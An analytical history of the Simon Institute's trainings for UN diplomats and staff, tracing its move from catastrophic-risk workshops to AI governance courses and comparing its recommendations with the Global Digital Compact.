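# The Simon Institute's trainings for UN diplomats, 2021 to 2026

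## The institute, its founders and its reasons for training diplomats

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI) is a non-profit think tank in Geneva that trains diplomats and United Nations staff. Its workshops, courses and briefings began in 2021 and first covered global catastrophic risks, which are risks of serious harm to humanity worldwide, and the interests of future generations. In 2023 the institute narrowed its work to the governance of artificial intelligence. Its founders, Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert, named it after Herbert Simon (1916–2001), the American political scientist and economist who formalised bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions under cognitive limits.

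### The founders

Stauffer and Seifert met in 2014 while studying international relations. A year later they founded EA Geneva, a local group of the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Stauffer went on to research complexity science and forecasting, advised the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on evidence-based policymaking, and worked at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, a University of Geneva body that connects researchers with international organisations. Seifert left university in 2016 to turn EA Geneva into a professional organisation. According to the European Leadership Network's short biography, *Konrad Seifert*, he also co-founded EA Switzerland and grew its annual budget to about half a million Swiss francs.

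SI grew out of a working group on "understanding and improving policymaking" that the two founders led for three years inside EA Geneva. They announced the institute on 29 March 2021 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile in a guide to digital policy, also gives 2021 as the founding year, but some accounts give 2020.

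That post, Stauffer and Seifert's *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* (2021), is the main source for why they did it. It is an unusually candid pitch to donors and fellow effective altruists. The founders gave themselves 24 months, until mid-March 2023, to show first signs of impact, after which their governing board would decide whether they had succeeded. The board included the psychologist Ralph Hertwig of the Max Planck Society and Catherine Rhodes, who then ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Hertwig described the board's job as finding out whether the founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases". The founders hoped surveys and case studies would show, among other things, that policymakers were using tools from the trainings in their work and understood catastrophic risks better. When a reader called these measures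 fuzzy, Seifert agreed and said SI would use its first pilots to establish baselines by the end of September 2021.

### Missions, delegates and international civil servants

Almost every government keeps a permanent mission in Geneva, a standing diplomatic office that represents the country at the UN, and most have another in New York. The diplomats in a mission follow negotiations, report home, and speak and vote on instructions from their capital. A large country can give each subject to a specialist, but a small one may have only a handful of diplomats to cover everything the UN does in a city, so the person who covers disarmament may also cover health, telecommunications and now AI. Diplomats also move to a new post every few years and take what they have learned with them.

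An international civil servant works for the UN or another international organisation, and the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. Civil servants draft reports, prepare meetings and run programmes, often for a whole career, but they cannot vote on resolutions. Training delegates can therefore affect what a country argues for, while training civil servants affects the analysis and options that delegates receive. In 2021 the founders dealt mostly with civil servants; the missions became more important later.

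The trainings came to serve a series of UN negotiations, each of which led to the next. In 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres published Our Common Agenda, a report proposing reforms of international cooperation, including a Summit of the Future. Member states held the summit in September 2024 and adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact (GDC), an agreement on digital technology and AI, as an annex. The compact led to two new bodies, which the General Assembly created on 26 August 2025: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a meeting of all member states and other participants. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) described this architecture as "mostly powerless", though able to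 set important agendas. The Global Dialogue first met in July 2026. That week, while UN meetings on AI were under way in Geneva, Chesterman and Hall (2026) called for a stronger body, an international AI agency, in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*.

### Better decisions before better proposals

None of this was scheduled in March 2021. The founders were thinking about what would follow the UN's development goals for 2030, so their theory of change, the steps by which they expected their work to have an effect, was general.

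They began with the long-term flourishing of civilisation. To achieve it, they argued, humanity has to foresee and reduce global catastrophic risks and build systems that can withstand shocks. Policymaking, in national governments and international organisations, is the most influential means people have of coordinating deliberately around shared values, so it is the place to work. They saw four things to improve there:

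- the stories societies tell about themselves, which should include future generations;
- institutions, which need reform so that they take those generations' interests into account;
- policy agendas, which should cover tail risks (unlikely but extreme events) and the ways such risks interact;
- decision-making itself, which should use evidence better and cope better with uncertainty, urgency, disagreement and groupthink.

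SI chose the last of these, expecting that people who decide better would be more able to bring about the rest.

The founders chose to train diplomats because they thought policymakers had too much information and too little time, so another report on catastrophic risk might only add to what they couldn't read. EA Funds' *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a page for donors, says that most think tanks supply information, while SI helps policy networks process the overload. By "policy networks" the founders meant everyone who has a hand in a policy, from officials and elected politicians to academics and lobbyists. Research centres at Cambridge and Oxford were already analysing catastrophic risks, and SI would help the people who were supposed to use that analysis.

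The evidence for the diagnosis was fairly thin. Stauffer and Seifert cited more than 50 interviews with policymakers and researchers, and reported that most of the policy actors interviewed saw a need for support, but busy people tend to say yes when asked if they could use help. It would take much more evidence to show that poor processing, rather than weak political will or conflicting national interests, keeps governments from acting on catastrophic risks.

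Starting with how officials make decisions also suited a new organisation with little standing. In the comments, Seifert conceded that longtermists, who hold that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions, had no fully worked-out policy designs ready to lobby for. Seifert called decision-making support a "middle way". With it, SI could offer officials something tangible, avoid conflicts of interest, and put off choosing what to advocate until it knew more. The founders therefore said they planned no policy recommendations or advocacy campaigns in the foreseeable future.

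This restraint did not make SI neutral, and it did not last. Seifert said in the same discussion that SI would keep making the general case that the long-term future matters more than current policy reflects and that catastrophic threats are badly neglected. In a later submission to the UN, *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, SI recommended that the compact focus on AI governance, and on foundation models (large, general-purpose AI systems) in particular.

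### Geneva, the UN and the word "longterm"

The founders chose to work with the UN, although national governments hold most of the power, for three reasons. First, nuclear war arises between countries and a pandemic crosses borders, so no state can deal with either alone, and every state is tempted to leave the effort to others. Second, they thought no one else was doing this work, since the longtermist policy organisations they knew of worked in the United States and Britain, and marginally in the EU. Third, they expected influence in Geneva to spread, because almost all governments are represented there and what happens there, they wrote, "ripples back to national governments".

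The last of these claims is the most important and has the least support. A diplomat who learns something in Geneva still has to interest a ministry at home. Arguably, the most important agreements are also made outside the UN. The United States and Russia negotiated New START, their nuclear arms treaty, directly with each other, while the Biological Weapons Convention, a multilateral treaty, runs on a tiny budget. A year after the launch, the founders described the UN as a source of symbolism with some power over agendas and policy design, which is a more modest claim and easier to defend. If the UN mainly shapes which problems governments discuss and in what terms, it is reasonable to try teaching the diplomats who take part in those discussions.

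The founders chose Geneva partly for strategic reasons and partly because they already lived there. They valued its central place in the UN system and its local foundations, which held about $17 billion, most of it unavailable to outsiders. They estimated that more people attend policy events in the city each year than the 300,000 who live there. They also considered Brussels but put it off until SI had proved its value.

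The founders put "longterm governance" in the institute's name, though a blander name might have seemed safer for a young organisation courting diplomats. They judged that concern for future generations was rare in international policy but already respectable, "not off-puttingly exotic", and cited the UN's sustainability agenda as evidence. They expected an explicit name to help them find allies and establish long-term governance as a field. They also thought that having their values in the name would make it harder to drift into projects that had little to do with those values.

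They were much warier of the other label, effective altruism. SI would not use it in its branding because it could damage SI's reputation, politicise the work and conflict with other EA activities. To limit the harm they might do, they planned to work with small groups through personal contacts and to run their trainings within the projects of established institutions, namely the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, the UN's training institute UNITAR and the Swiss mission.

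### Insider work or public advocacy

Within a day, a reader posting as MichaelA, who had also commented on a draft, challenged this low-profile plan in the comments under the announcement. MichaelA questioned the claim that a new group must build up its capacity before it recommends anything in public. MichaelA suggested that the group could instead make specific recommendations privately to a few key people, which might work especially well for cheap, technical policies that most of the public ignores. MichaelA also asked whether anyone had compared the good and harm done by past groups that started with public campaigns, quiet lobbying or capacity-building.

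Seifert replied that the plan already included targeted advocacy, since it helps a newcomer identify allies and test ideas on a small scale. Seifert also cited research, strongest for the United States, finding that the success of an advocacy campaign does not correlate with its budget but does correlate with the advocate's connections and knowledge of institutions. Insider strategies therefore seemed more promising, though Seifert added that the comparison could use more scrutiny. I agree, because success may also bring connections, and findings about American lobbying may not apply to the UN, where delegates take instructions from their governments. MichaelA, who already leaned towards insider work, said the findings slightly strengthened that view.

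MichaelA then brought up climate change and the civil rights movement, where public pressure seems to have created openings that insiders could not have made alone. Seifert answered that public attention is hard to steer once roused, and that policymakers under pressure want to show that they are trying and will often do whatever looks best at that moment. In Seifert's words, "public advocacy doesn’t create windows of opportunity, it creates windows of implementation", meaning that pressure helps once proposals are ready and only need a push. Seifert allowed that someone with only one attempt might as well try a public campaign, but said that anyone with more time should become a trusted insider.

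Another reason for training international civil servants was that they have no voters whom a campaign could mobilise. MichaelA pointed out that delegates answer to governments and governments answer to voters, who seemed to have shifted some countries' positions on nuclear weapons treaties. This objection has grown stronger as SI's trainings have turned more towards missions. An objection about timing has also grown stronger. Seifert expected most of SI's impact to come in 5 to 20 years and thought that no new organisation could act urgently, because established ones first want to see that it lasts. Two years later the institute moved into AI, where few people would plan on that schedule.

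### Who paid

Some of the institute's prospective funders doubted that it was cautious enough. At the launch, the founders had funding for themselves until the end of 2021 and were seeking between $113,000 and about $2 million. By their own account, they received about CHF 144,000 (some $156,000) in the first year. Their main target was EA Funds, a group of grant-making funds within the effective altruism movement. They sent it six proposals worth about $600,000 and received $46,000.

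The founders attributed this mainly to worry about downside risk, the chance that clumsy engagement would do more harm than good, for instance by confusing diplomats about important ideas or putting off allies. SI had little track record to ease that worry, and funders thought an organisation would be harder to shut down than a project by two people. The EA Infrastructure Fund paid for a minimal version so that it could see some results first. As a condition of the grant, the founders agreed not to pursue other grants above CHF 100,000 until March 2022. The fund was also wary of the wider field. In *May-August 2021*, a report on the fund's grants that does not discuss SI, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) wrote that work on "improving institutions" needed stronger strategic foundations before it could use much money productively.

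After a year, the founders thought the worry was exaggerated. They reported that longtermists with experience of international policy did not find the work particularly risky, and that those who knew the UN less were more anxious. They also argued that the shortage of money was itself a risk, since it left nobody to deal with a crisis. Seifert was then the only full-time worker, and Stauffer was living on a salary from the University of Geneva. The Swiss government had agreed to pay CHF 50,000 for a project on the governance of existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects), and private donors had given about CHF 68,000.

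Larger sums came in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), which had rejected an earlier application, listed $381,000 for SI from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, an encyclopedia entry last edited that July, records a further $820,000 from the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November. Reynolds's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that the fund's team had resigned, with many of its committed grants in doubt. The entry counts the $820,000 as received, but it is unclear how much had reached SI by November or whether SI had to return any. Those running FTX's bankruptcy later collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court.

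In 2024 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended a grant to SI of $1,461,194 over two years. That was about $730,000 a year, nearly five times what SI had raised in its first year. The grant came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI, but it was for general support, so SI could spend it on trainings or anything else. Open Philanthropy's grant page describes SI as a think tank that works on global catastrophic risks and for "present and future generations". Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists the same grant but describes SI as working on international cooperation in governing frontier AI, and does not mention future generations.

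## Workshops on catastrophic risk and future generations, 2021 to 2023

SI wanted to bring officials together in person for hours or days at a time, but the COVID-19 pandemic made this difficult in its first year, from March 2021 to March 2022. It still developed three formats: a table-top exercise, a workshop that brought researchers and officials together, and a workshop that taught researchers how the UN works. Most of the detail comes from SI's own review of the year, a 2022 post on the EA Forum in which it also asked for about $4 million.

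### The pandemic exercise

In a table-top exercise, a facilitator describes an invented crisis, usually in stages, and the participants discuss what they would do at each stage with the information they have. The format suited the two aims that EA Funds gives for SI's trainings. Officials were to practise skills and tools for group decisions while learning about extreme risks and why it matters to reduce them.

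SI's three-hour exercise dealt with an outbreak of an engineered pathogen, a germ that someone has deliberately made or altered. It was meant to teach participants how governments and international organisations would manage such an outbreak. Health ministries and the World Health Organization (WHO) are mainly responsible for natural epidemics, but an engineered one could be an attack or a laboratory accident, so disarmament diplomats and security services would also have a role.

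The Geneva Science-Policy Interface agreed to pay CHF 30,000 for work on the exercise. SI says developing it taught the founders a lot about biological risks and created new opportunities. The UN Library and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which trains diplomats and military officers, invited SI to run table-top exercises.

Getting diplomats to take part was harder, because three hours is a large part of a working day and many would also have needed security clearance. SI did not explain why they would need clearance, and a commenter under the review asked. The reason could be that a diplomat who responds realistically, even to an invented crisis, may reveal how well prepared their own government is.

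SI concluded that it should take the exercise into the "vetted spaces" where diplomats already worked. Most of those are national, so it thought Geneva's missions and existing training programmes were the best place to start. It planned to run the exercise three times with the Geneva Science-Policy Interface. However, the review's list of outputs includes the exercise only as "developed", while two other formats are listed as "developed and ran". This suggests that after a year, SI had probably not yet run its most ambitious training for diplomats with any diplomats.

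### Researchers and officials

The formats that reached an audience were at least as much for researchers as for officials. Clarissa Rios Rojas of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) asked SI to help design a series of workshops, and the two organisations ran one online over two days. Of the roughly 30 participants, half were existential-risk researchers and half managed risk in international organisations. The organisers also drew on people in disarmament and disaster reduction. They wanted to build a "science-policy interface", a network in which researchers and officials share knowledge and align their work more closely. CSER's *A Science Policy Interface for GCR* lists an online workshop in October 2021, which seems to be this one, followed by monthly meetings in early 2022 and an in-person workshop in October 2022.

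The group published its report in February 2023. *Building a Science-Policy Interface for tackling the Global Governance* (Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, 2023) set out to explain how the two communities could work together. It gave three reasons why research on catastrophic risk is especially hard to bring to policymakers. The field is young, so it cannot offer very solid conclusions or recommendations. Officials are not looking for the research, because its subject is on no existing agenda. It also competes for attention with ordinary risks, which are hard enough to govern.

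SI designed another two-day workshop for researchers at Trajan House, an Oxford building that housed several effective altruism organisations. *International Policymaking for Longtermists*, an undated set of draft slides by Stauffer, Seifert and Ammann, seems to belong to it. The slides divide the material into two three-hour modules. The first explains that international policy changes mostly in small steps, with occasional jumps when attention shifts, and through diplomats who bargain with other countries and their own capitals at the same time. The second covers how to get involved without doing damage. One slide rates the field's conceptual knowledge, such as the idea that catastrophes are cascades of events, as "medium", and its knowledge of what governments should do as "very low".

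The event closest to the problem SI identified when it was founded was about complexity and information overload in decision-making. SI held it with the Geneva Science-Policy Interface and the UN Research Institute for Social Development. Eighty people attended, and the speakers came from the European Commission, WHO and the Institute for Government, a British think tank.

In November 2021, biosecurity researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute came to Geneva to watch a meeting of the countries that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention. They asked SI for help, and it gave them practical information and arranged lunches and dinners, including a dinner with senior people from important national delegations and international organisations. The researchers got a private look at how diplomacy works, and SI says it used the evening to introduce the officials to existential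 risk.

### What COVID-19 changed

The dinner was one of only two major events SI managed to hold in person that year. The other was a public talk by Lalitha Sundaram of CSER on catastrophic biological risks, held in the summer of 2021 alongside a meeting of experts on the Biological Weapons Convention. Few people came, because of COVID restrictions and because the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, was unavailable.

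SI cancelled the Trajan House workshop to avoid spreading the virus and ran a two-hour online session instead. UN events in March 2021 also moved online, as did the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's yearly review of its development goals, in July 2021. SI had interviewed 28 experts for the forum and prepared a two-hour workshop on behavioural science and existential risk, but instead delivered an online session with a talk on the behavioural science of evidence-based decision-making. The shorter slots did not suit formats that depend on people spending time together, which SI said made the sessions less valuable.

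### Existential risk for a UN audience

The founders also found the subject harder to explain than they had expected. Optimistic officials wanted to talk about progress, and talk of extinction put them off. Researchers' proposed solutions often sounded techno-utopian to people who think of a good future as living sustainably within the planet's limits. Many officials also understood the distribution of risks less well than the Simon Institute had assumed. A typical response, in the institute's paraphrase, was to ask why anyone should focus on unlikely things when 99 per cent of what is already happening seems dangerous.

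Officials could reasonably ask why they should prioritize unlikely catastrophes, and a short workshop is a poor place to answer. The usual answer compares expected harm, so a small chance of everyone dying can outweigh a large chance of a few people dying. To accept this, an official has to trust estimates of very rare events and weigh them against their government's needs this year. SI thought officials would need either repeated contact or a shared point of reference. COVID-19 and, after February 2022, the nuclear danger around the war in Ukraine provided two such points of reference, which SI called "a blessing in disguise" for this purpose.

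SI also concluded that it would have to speak differently to different UN bodies, since some think in terms of security and others in terms of development, human rights or sustainability. It recognized that describing its work one way to disarmament diplomats and another way to Oxford philosophers might confuse both. Some of its wording already struck researchers as too loose and officials as too theoretical. SI planned at least two studies to test its messages.

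### The first-year figures and a critic

SI counted 18 events and 504 attendees in its first year. The event count matches the review's appendix, which lists ten talks and eight other items, including the table-top exercise. Several of the talks were for effective altruism groups in Norway and Germany or for academics in Cambridge, Oxford and London. The attendance figure covers all the events, and SI did not say how many attendees were diplomats or UN staff.

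The review gives numerical ratings only for the event on information overload, which attendees scored 4 or 5 out of 5. These scores are weak evidence because people who choose to attend an event tend to like it, and scores can't show whether anyone later made a decision differently. For the CSER workshop, SI relied on comments from Rios Rojas, who called its contribution instrumental, and from participants, who said the opportunities and insights surprised them.

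SI reported that the dinner cost it between $6,000 and $7,000, including staff time, and that a biosecurity grant-maker said they would have paid about $50,000 for it. The grant-maker did not pay this amount, and belonged to the same longtermist circle as the hosts and their guests from Oxford. Most of the benefits SI described were also for the researchers: contacts, inside information and a better sense of how delegations behave. The valuation may be a good measure of what access to diplomats is worth to researchers, but it is little evidence of what the diplomats learned.

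A commenter called Nuño questioned whether the UN matters at all. Nuño had started out assuming that it is "decidedly mediocre and not that relevant", and the review did little to change that view. Nuño had once tried to find out how the UN's development goals affected American aid spending, but could not tell. Nuño wanted SI to estimate how much its $4 million would improve Our Common Agenda and how much money the agenda would influence.

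Nuño's second doubt was about how much credit SI deserved. SI did most of its work with partners, so he could not tell what would have happened without it, such as whether the CSER workshops would have gone ahead anyway, or how much less likely the Oxford researchers would have been to meet those officials on their own. SI had asked itself the same question for the review, but described its answers as "at best, educated guesses".

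Nuño still thought that a grant to SI made sense as a gamble with a modest chance of a large benefit. SI called the critiques "very reasonable" and said it had meant to answer in depth, but that doing so was "continuously not the best use of time". It added that it had secured about two years of funding, and accepted that Nuño might "understandably remain on the fence". Nuño later said that the criticism had set an "inhuman" bar for people running an organisation and should have been private.

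The draft slides contain a fuller answer to the first doubt. Stauffer and colleagues granted that the UN is weak and noted that its budget, roughly $50 billion, was smaller than Switzerland's. They argued that nothing can replace it, because some instruments, such as global treaties, exist only at that level, and that small countries matter, since a catastrophe can begin in any of them. They replied to the objection that nobody can trace the effects of such work by saying that a lack of evidence is no reason to stay away, and that getting involved is how one finds out where it isn't worthwhile. The last point is fair for a pilot project, but only if somebody checks whether the work was worthwhile. SI promised a more systematic assessment of its impact for the third quarter of 2022.

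### The reports for the UN's disaster-risk office

SI had reported that, as a result of the CSER workshop, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a global body of scientific organisations, wanted to understand catastrophic risks better. In one of several smaller complaints, Nuño called this "extremely non-committal" and asked what would come of it.

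A report followed in September 2023, when UNDRR published *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), with authors from all four organisations. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* used a literature review, two expert consultations and 254 survey responses to identify which of the 302 hazards on a UN list could grow into a global catastrophe. Ten qualified, including deadly pandemics, volcanic gases, nuclear weapons and armed conflict between states. The report added climate change and AI, which it treated as processes that can create other hazards or make them worse. The UN list did not seem to include AI.

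This is the best sign that the early workshops had some lasting effect, but SI itself paid for the literature review and the survey. UNDRR and the Science Council had also named existential risk as a research priority in a joint framework in 2021, according to Rios Rojas and colleagues, so the workshop may have strengthened an existing interest.

Stauffer and colleagues also applied SI's lessons about framing in the report. They analysed catastrophe in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which disaster officials use every day, and used COVID-19 as a benchmark. The pandemic killed about 0.1 per cent of the world's population, and they put the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly a hundred times that. UNDRR based an online event, the *Global Risk Dialogue*, on the report, so the material reached people outside SI's own workshops.

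UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023) is a 61-page paper on biotechnology and AI for the midterm review of the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk from 2015 to 2030. Digital Watch credits SI with delivering the paper and calls it the first UN report on the subject. SI also held a workshop with the UN Development Programme on rapid technological change and "risk-informed development", a phrase from the paper's subtitle.

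### Future-proofing the UN

By then most of SI's effort was going into Our Common Agenda. SI said the Secretary-General's office had asked for its help. It judged that 17 of the report's 69 proposals were directly relevant to longtermist goals, including a declaration on future generations, a UN envoy to speak for them and a regular report on global risks. Governments were then due to take up the agenda at a summit in September 2023, but they did so a year later.

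To support the agenda, SI held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" over about six months, ending in early 2023. It described the participants as academic experts, national delegates, international civil servants, business people and civil society, a much wider group than the researchers and risk officials who took part in 2021. One workshop, in January 2023, was probably "Future-proofing the Multilateral System", which Digital Watch describes. Participants there discussed how to use forecasting in work on the UN's development goals, how to manage the risks of biotechnology and AI, and whether common technical standards could make countries' rules on technology more similar.

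In September 2023 SI ran a foresight workshop on frontier technologies with the UN Futures Lab Network, which connects people working on foresight across the UN. Foresight means thinking through several possible futures rather than predicting one, and participants considered how various technologies might develop. The focus on technology was a change from 2021, when the founders wanted their training to improve how officials make decisions on any subject.

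### The narrowing to AI

SI narrowed its work to AI governance during 2023 because, according to Digital Watch, it recognised AI as "one of the most consequential technologies of our time". A year earlier, SI had planned to work on existential risk in general until at least 2025, rather than specialise in particular threats such as AI or engineered pathogens, because the general approach suited international discussion and kept SI from looking "too partisan".

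The workshops had helped to move the Simon Institute (SI) towards AI. In early 2023 SI reported that AI had emerged from them as an important focus for the Global Digital Compact, on which the UN was then collecting submissions. SI had also brought AI safety experts to Geneva to compare short-term and long-term risks. AI therefore offered a text that governments were about to negotiate and that diplomats would have to understand, which catastrophic risk in general had lacked.

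The reason in the profile does not explain why SI gave up biotechnology. The Sendai study had covered it alongside AI, and it had been the subject of the dinner, the Geneva talk and the table-top exercise. Governments were negotiating a pandemic agreement at WHO in Geneva, where SI was based, so many diplomats might have used a three-hour session on engineered outbreaks. But SI was still small, and specialising in one technology gave it a better chance of knowing more than the people it taught.

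## The 2024 AI governance course for UN missions in New York

Governments were due to negotiate the Global Digital Compact (GDC) in New York in the spring of 2024, and few of the diplomats there specialized in AI. On 6 February SI held a one-day course on AI governance for them, and repeated it the next day. Its partners were the New York office of UNITAR, the UN's training institute, and the permanent mission of Costa Rica, a country that later helped set up the UN's new AI bodies. Over 60 people from dozens of countries attended, according to UNITAR (2024).

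Two years earlier, SI had struggled to get diplomats to attend its pandemic exercise and had decided to go to places where they already worked, as it did for this course. Participants needed a UN Headquarters pass to get in, and UNITAR charged no fee. Having a mission as co-host probably helped attendance too, since diplomats may find it easier to give up a day for a colleague's event than for a think tank's.

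The organisers designed the day for missions' "technical and diplomatic experts", especially those working on the GDC, and required no prior knowledge, according to the programme, UNITAR's *Training course on AI governance for UN missions in New York*. They promised that participants would leave able to answer six questions:

- What is the current state of AI research and development?
- What might AI do to economies, societies and politics?
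- Why is AI hard to govern?
- What are some possible ways to govern it?
- What role can the UN play?
- How does AI fit into the GDC?

Governments were about to negotiate the UN's role and AI's place in the compact. A trainer could set out the options on both subjects but not teach a correct answer.

Digital Watch reports that SI has also trained New York missions in French, but doesn't give a date or name any partners. A French edition would make sense because French is a working language of the UN and many French-speaking countries have small missions.

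### The four sessions

Marco Suazo, the head of UNITAR's New York office, and Maritza Chan, Costa Rica's ambassador, opened the course. Maxime Stauffer and Belinda Cleeland of SI then gave a technical introduction to what AI is, who develops it and where it may be heading. They also explained the differences between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, general AI, which would do most of what people can do, and superintelligence, which would far outperform people.

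The second session was about risks and opportunities. SI had learned in its first year that talk of extinction put officials off. According to the programme, this session would explore AI's effects "through the lens of sustainable development", a subject every mission already deals with. It included a scenario-building exercise. Participants in such exercises usually pick a few things that could go either way, such as how fast a technology improves or who controls it, and work out what the world would look like in each case. This is less demanding for diplomats than a table-top exercise, because they don't have to act out a government's response to a crisis. Stauffer and Cleeland also used scenarios to explore how the UN could influence AI governance and what part AI should play in the GDC.

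After lunch, the third session turned to governance. It covered existing initiatives, why AI is hard to govern, and the functions that international institutions might perform. In its account of the session, UNITAR stressed that AI is a diverse technology and needs different models of governance.

Lewis Ho, who worked on long-term strategy and governance at Google DeepMind, joined the course as an expert guest. Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues had published *International Institutions for Advanced AI* in 2023, in which they described four bodies that governments could create:

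- **A Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts to a consensus on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- **An Advanced AI Governance Organisation** would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does similar work for nuclear power.
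- **A Frontier AI Collaborative** would be a partnership of governments and companies that develops or buys advanced AI and gives poorer countries access to it, as the Gavi alliance does with vaccines.
- **An AI Safety Project** would give leading researchers the computing power and the access to advanced models that they need for safety research. The closest comparison is CERN, the European physics laboratory.

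Ho and colleagues saw difficulties with all four models. A commission would have little settled science to report and could become politicised. Standards might not keep up with the technology, and the countries that matter most might not join. Wider access to powerful systems could help people misuse them, and a joint safety project might draw researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. The models would have fitted the third session well, but UNITAR mentions the paper only to introduce Ho, so it is unclear whether the participants heard about them.

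The guest at the last session, on the UN's role, was Renata Dwan (misspelled "Renata Dawn" by UNITAR), a special adviser in the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. According to her Doha Forum speaker biography, Dwan led the office's support for drafting the GDC. Participants could therefore question someone close to the text before they started negotiating it. According to UNITAR, the session ended with the conclusion that the UN was "at an early stage of AI governance" and that the compact was a significant opportunity to go further.

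### What the diplomats were negotiating

In February the compact was still only a list of possible elements, with a section on emerging technologies including AI. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia published the list that month. They were leading the negotiations as co-facilitators, which meant that they drafted the compact and revised it after hearing from other governments. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a guide to the process, gives the dates that followed. Member states discussed the elements on 29 February, and written comments were due by 8 March. Sweden and Zambia released the first full text, the "zero draft", on 1 April, and governments went through it on 5 April, 2 May and 16 May.

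The course was therefore well timed. A participant had about three weeks to prepare for the February discussion and eight before the draft appeared.

The negotiations lasted longer than planned. The co-facilitators issued a second revision on 26 June and then put a third under a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless a government objects within 72 hours. More than ten governments had objected by 17 July, according to *On why the UN Global Digital Compact is a Trojan horse* (2024), a blog post hostile to the compact. The text went through at least four revisions before member states adopted the compact on 22 September.

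Much of the argument was about money and development. The zero draft opened with a promise to limit the "misuse and missed use" of technology. The opening of the June revision, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), instead stated that closing digital divides would need "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation", which is diplomatic language for funding.

The compact's provisions on AI became looser between April and September. In the zero draft, reproduced by Digital Watch, Sweden and Zambia proposed a scientific panel that would report every six months and give early warnings where necessary, an annual global dialogue, and an AI fund with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. In the adopted compact, governments agreed to create the panel, but set no timetable for its reports, and to hold the dialogue alongside existing UN meetings. Instead of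 creating the fund, they asked the Secretary-General to suggest ways of financing AI training and resources through voluntary contributions. They also called the UN's role in AI governance "important", where the draft had called it "central".

### SI's recommendations and the adopted text

About a year before the course, SI had told the UN what it wanted from the compact. In early 2023, after its workshops on "future-proofing" the UN, SI read the submissions other organisations had made by 31 January and wrote its own to cover what they had left out. It focused on foundation models and argued that developers "grow" these systems more than they design them, cannot predict which abilities will appear as they add computing power, and cannot explain how the systems reach their conclusions. On this view, bias, misinformation and a possible loss of human control have a common source, so people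 who worry about different harms can support the same remedies.

The explanation is mostly sound and would suit a beginner, but it contains at least one error. SI described Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" as a set of hard-coded rules. It is actually a method of training a model to follow written principles, and the model can still break them.

SI's main recommendations compare with the two versions of the compact as follows.

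| SI's submission, early 2023 | Zero draft, April 2024 | Adopted compact, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards that can differ between countries but work together | A call for standards bodies to harmonise AI standards, including on safety | A call for standards bodies to promote interoperable AI standards, including on safety |
| Public sharing of AI incidents, with common rules for reporting them | No provision | No provision |
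| Whistleblowing rights for people who work on advanced AI | No provision | No provision |
| An international forum to coordinate auditors of advanced AI, like one the IAEA runs for nuclear regulators | No forum | No forum |
| Scholarships for experts from poorer countries, and AI forecasters at the UN | Training programmes and a $100 million fund | Partnerships on training, and a request for funding options |
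| Accountability for foundation models | Accountability as a general principle for technology | Transparency, accountability and human oversight for AI in general |

Only SI's 2023 recommendation on standards closely matches the compact. The recommendations on training and accountability match in a general way, and the compact leaves out incident sharing, whistleblowing and the audit forum. SI's recommendations did not include the scientific panel or the global dialogue, the most important things the compact did for AI.

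Even the wording on standards is weak evidence of influence. SI had written that standards "need not be uniform" as long as they were interoperable, and between April and September "interoperable" replaced "harmonise". A diplomat who took the course could have asked for that change, but so could a delegate who had never heard of SI. Governments often resist harmonisation because it suggests that they will have to adopt someone else's rules, and "interoperable" already appeared in many parts of the zero draft.

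Many others were also asking for action on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, gathered 41 people from 25 organisations to write recommendations for the compact. The Secretary-General had proposed an advisory body on AI in May 2023, and that body asked for regular scientific assessments of where AI was heading in its interim report that December. Wainaina and Marani recalled in *A New Era In Digital Governance* that, after the zero draft came out, they had urged governments to fill the gaps in AI governance. Any of these could have affected the text, and so could SI's own submission, which went to the UN long before the course.

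The participants were also self-selected. Missions that sent someone for a day of training on the GDC probably cared about its AI provisions already, so they might have argued for stronger ones anyway. To trace an effect, a researcher would need to know which missions attended and compare their statements before and after the course with those of other missions. A delegate's account of changing a proposal because of the course would also help.

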